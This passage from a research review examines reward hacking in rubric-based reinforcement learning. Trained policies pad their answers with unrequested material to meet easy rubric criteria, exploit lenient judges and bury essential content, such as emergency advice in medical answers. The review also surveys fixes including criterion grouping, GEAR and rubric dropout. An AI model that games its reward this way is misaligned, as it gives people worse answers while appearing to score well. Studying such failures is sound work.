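ProRubric's answers were longer than those from the run with the lower limit, yet more appropriate, so length doesn't explain the difference between the rewards. But even the lower-limit run's answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment can't show that length was harmless.

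The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but most of the gain in coverage disappeared. A milder penalty combined with ProRubric gave a better compromise, scoring 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness.

The best medical result used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model to imitate existing responses, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about 35 for coverage. The rubrics were evidently good enough for selecting examples, even though optimizing a policy directly against them went wrong. Imitation also hurt performance elsewhere, including a loss of 5.7 points on a medical exam.

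### Missing criteria or misleading sums

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. The two explanations lead to different fixes. The rubric's author needs to add a criterion for the figure if the turnover rubric lacks one, but needs to change the sum if that criterion exists and four contextual details can outweigh it.

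Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges shows that the rubric score and overall quality diverged. It doesn't establish which of these explanations is correct, because they trained all their policies on a weighted sum of similar criteria.

Grouping the original criteria is a better test because it leaves their wording unchanged. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, so how the criteria are combined clearly matters. But grouping also changed the judge's task, from a verdict on each criterion to one on each group. The researchers didn't report a run that kept the separate verdicts and multiplied them afterward, which would have isolated the effect of the arithmetic. Grouping also relies on the judge to notice when part of a group is missing, the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data.

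Another run in the same study supports the first explanation. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric: whether the response answered what was asked, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised it from 36.8 to 43.1. Together, grouping and the added criterion recovered about 61% of the loss.

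The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of their method. Part of its effect may therefore come from training the model on what the test measures. For a developer who wants responsive answers, though, this overlap is a reason to include it. The judge applied the criterion unreliably: when DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures it had recorded for the untrained model's answers, about half were unwarranted.

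In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also improved training by changing only the criteria. One language model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For a question about the capital of France, the original rubric gave full marks to a response that named Paris but placed it in Asia. The revised rubric also checked the city's location. Policies trained on an equally weighted sum of the revised criteria had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics.

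Even the unrepaired rubrics improved most of the results in that study, so adding up criterion scores doesn't always do harm. In one set of prompts, the rubrics averaged only four or five criteria, compared with dozens in the medical training data. Short rubrics may have helped by giving the policy fewer easy criteria to meet, but the researchers didn't test this.

Verifier error is a third possible cause. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge was more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The criteria that this judge marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet made up 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria for the untrained model's answers, and 44% to 46% for answers from the policies trained on the weighted sum. The policies may have learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward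 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a judge to see how they trigger reward hacking. Such a test can show that a biased judge is enough to cause reward hacking, but not how much of the medical loss was due to judge bias.

Changing the weights alone seems less promising. The run with more weight on critical criteria did no better than the ordinary sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If a judge gives a response 0.9 with the figure and 0.1 without it, but 0.6 with the dates and 0.4 without them, the figure moves the total four times as much as the dates.

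*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of criterion scores with a method from educational testing. The method treats criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and estimates the overall quality that best explains which criteria a response passes and fails. This raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points, but that share only measures coverage. The method also assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion, which is false when a policy meets the easy criteria and misses the important one.

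### Science, conversation and writing

The damage varied by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored policies in four subjects on the same general criteria: whether a response addresses the main request first, adapts to the person's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
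|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Scientific criteria often required work such as deriving the minimum energy for a reaction. Just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 scientific answers. But correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, so the policy could increase its reward by writing more.

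In science, ProRubric, which rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 points of the loss. Grouping the criteria in their original wording, rewriting them one by one, and using a single overall score each recovered at most 3.2 points. This limits the case against summing the criteria, because changing the arithmetic without the wording recovered less than half as much as ProRubric.

The judges disagreed about whether the scientific answers had become worse. In 300 comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model 262 times and the untrained one 3 times. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 151 times and the trained one 15 times. The trained model's answers covered more but also repeated more and included more unneeded material, and the judges weighed these differently.

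People asking questions differ in the same way. Breadth is useful to someone who wants every known method for an experiment. On a test of such research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9, because it sometimes left out less common methods.

Writing improved under both rewards, and the researchers don't know why. Unrequested material raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, more than in science, yet the trained policy's answers became more appropriate. So a reward that favors extra content doesn't always make answers worse. Extra detail may do less harm in a story or essay than in medical advice, but that is a guess.

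### Credit without its prerequisite

Some criteria matter only if a response has met another one. For example, an explanation of what an eight-point fall will save is of little use if the response never establishes the fall. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false credit propagation" for a reward that counts such a criterion even though its prerequisite is missing. This can happen even when the verdict on each criterion is correct, because the mistake is in how the verdicts are combined.

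Their method, GEAR, starts with a map of which criteria depend on which. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful. Let p be the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion and g the probability that it meets the prerequisite. With one prerequisite, the adjusted probability is:

q = p × (g + (1 − g) × λ)

λ is the share of a criterion's credit that remains if its prerequisite is missing. Lv and colleagues use 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite.

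Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a response explains the savings but only 10% sure that it gives the turnover figure, and the figure is a strong prerequisite. The adjusted probability is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. A weighted sum would count 0.9. If the judge is 60% sure about the figure, the adjusted probability is 0.61.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with hard gates, which remove all credit when a prerequisite fails. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal tests.

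| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the sum they were meant to correct, probably because judges make mistakes and one wrong verdict on a hard gate can remove all the credit a response deserves. Making the turnover figure a condition of any reward would carry the same risk, but it may be less fragile than a rubric full of gates because it needs only one, on a fact that is easy to check.

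These results show that a better way of combining criteria can raise test scores, but they don't settle the dispute over causes. The medical and writing tests also use rubrics, so a policy could score higher on them by covering more criteria without giving more appropriate answers.

### Removing criteria at random

Another remedy is to make the reward less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as always ending with a tidy summary, then raises the reward only some of the time.

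Without dropout, their eight-billion-parameter medical policy improved for about 240 steps according to both the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's rose to 72%. The next table gives averages for the later part of training. Overclaimed criteria are those that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

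| Criteria removed | Medicine, stronger judge | Medicine, overclaimed | Science, stronger judge | Science, overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also did worse than the ordinary reward. Most results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

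Dropout works less well when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria both require a bulleted list and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Random removal has a drawback when a question has one essential answer. At a rate of 50%, the criterion for the turnover figure would be missing from about half of the training steps, and in those steps the model would earn rewards only for the contextual details. The researchers mention that chosen criteria could be protected from removal, but they didn't test this.

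### From these studies to "how much" questions

None of these studies reports separately how a trained policy answers "how much" questions. Their results come mostly from medical advice, scientific explanations and writing, so applying them to the recruiters reply is an inference.

The closest material is a pair of training rubrics printed in *Rubric Dropout*. One has 16 criteria for answering what age range is typical for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in young children. The sentence "Nursemaid's elbow most commonly occurs between 1 and 4 years of age" answers the question but meets only about three criteria, because it gives the main range, stays on the subject and is brief. A response that gives no ages could meet six by using two medical names for the condition twice each, mentioning "ligament laxity" and listing anatomical reasons why older children rarely get it.

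If all criteria had equal weight, the response without an age range would score 6/16, or 0.38, and the direct answer 3/16, or 0.19. The paper doesn't include the weights, so the actual ranking may differ. The other rubric, for a question about the probability of a dice roll, also has 16 criteria. One is giving the final answer of 1/2, and another is using at least four numbered sections with headings.

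Under these rubrics, training can reward the wrong response to a question about a number, but a policy would not necessarily learn to write that response. A policy that can produce the figure would score highest by giving it along with every contextual detail, because the figure earns credit too. The medical results suggest the same outcome. In one answer by the policy trained on a weighted sum, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters. A business answer might similarly describe the recruiters and the training at length before mentioning the eight points.

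A policy is more likely to leave out the figure when it lacks the information or when the rubric doesn't require it. Researchers could test this directly by giving a policy the company's records and asking it all four turnover questions before and after training. They would measure how often the responses included the figure and how far into the response it appeared. They could repeat the test without the records to see whether the responses acknowledged that the figure was unavailable, gave a made-up number, or described the recruiters.
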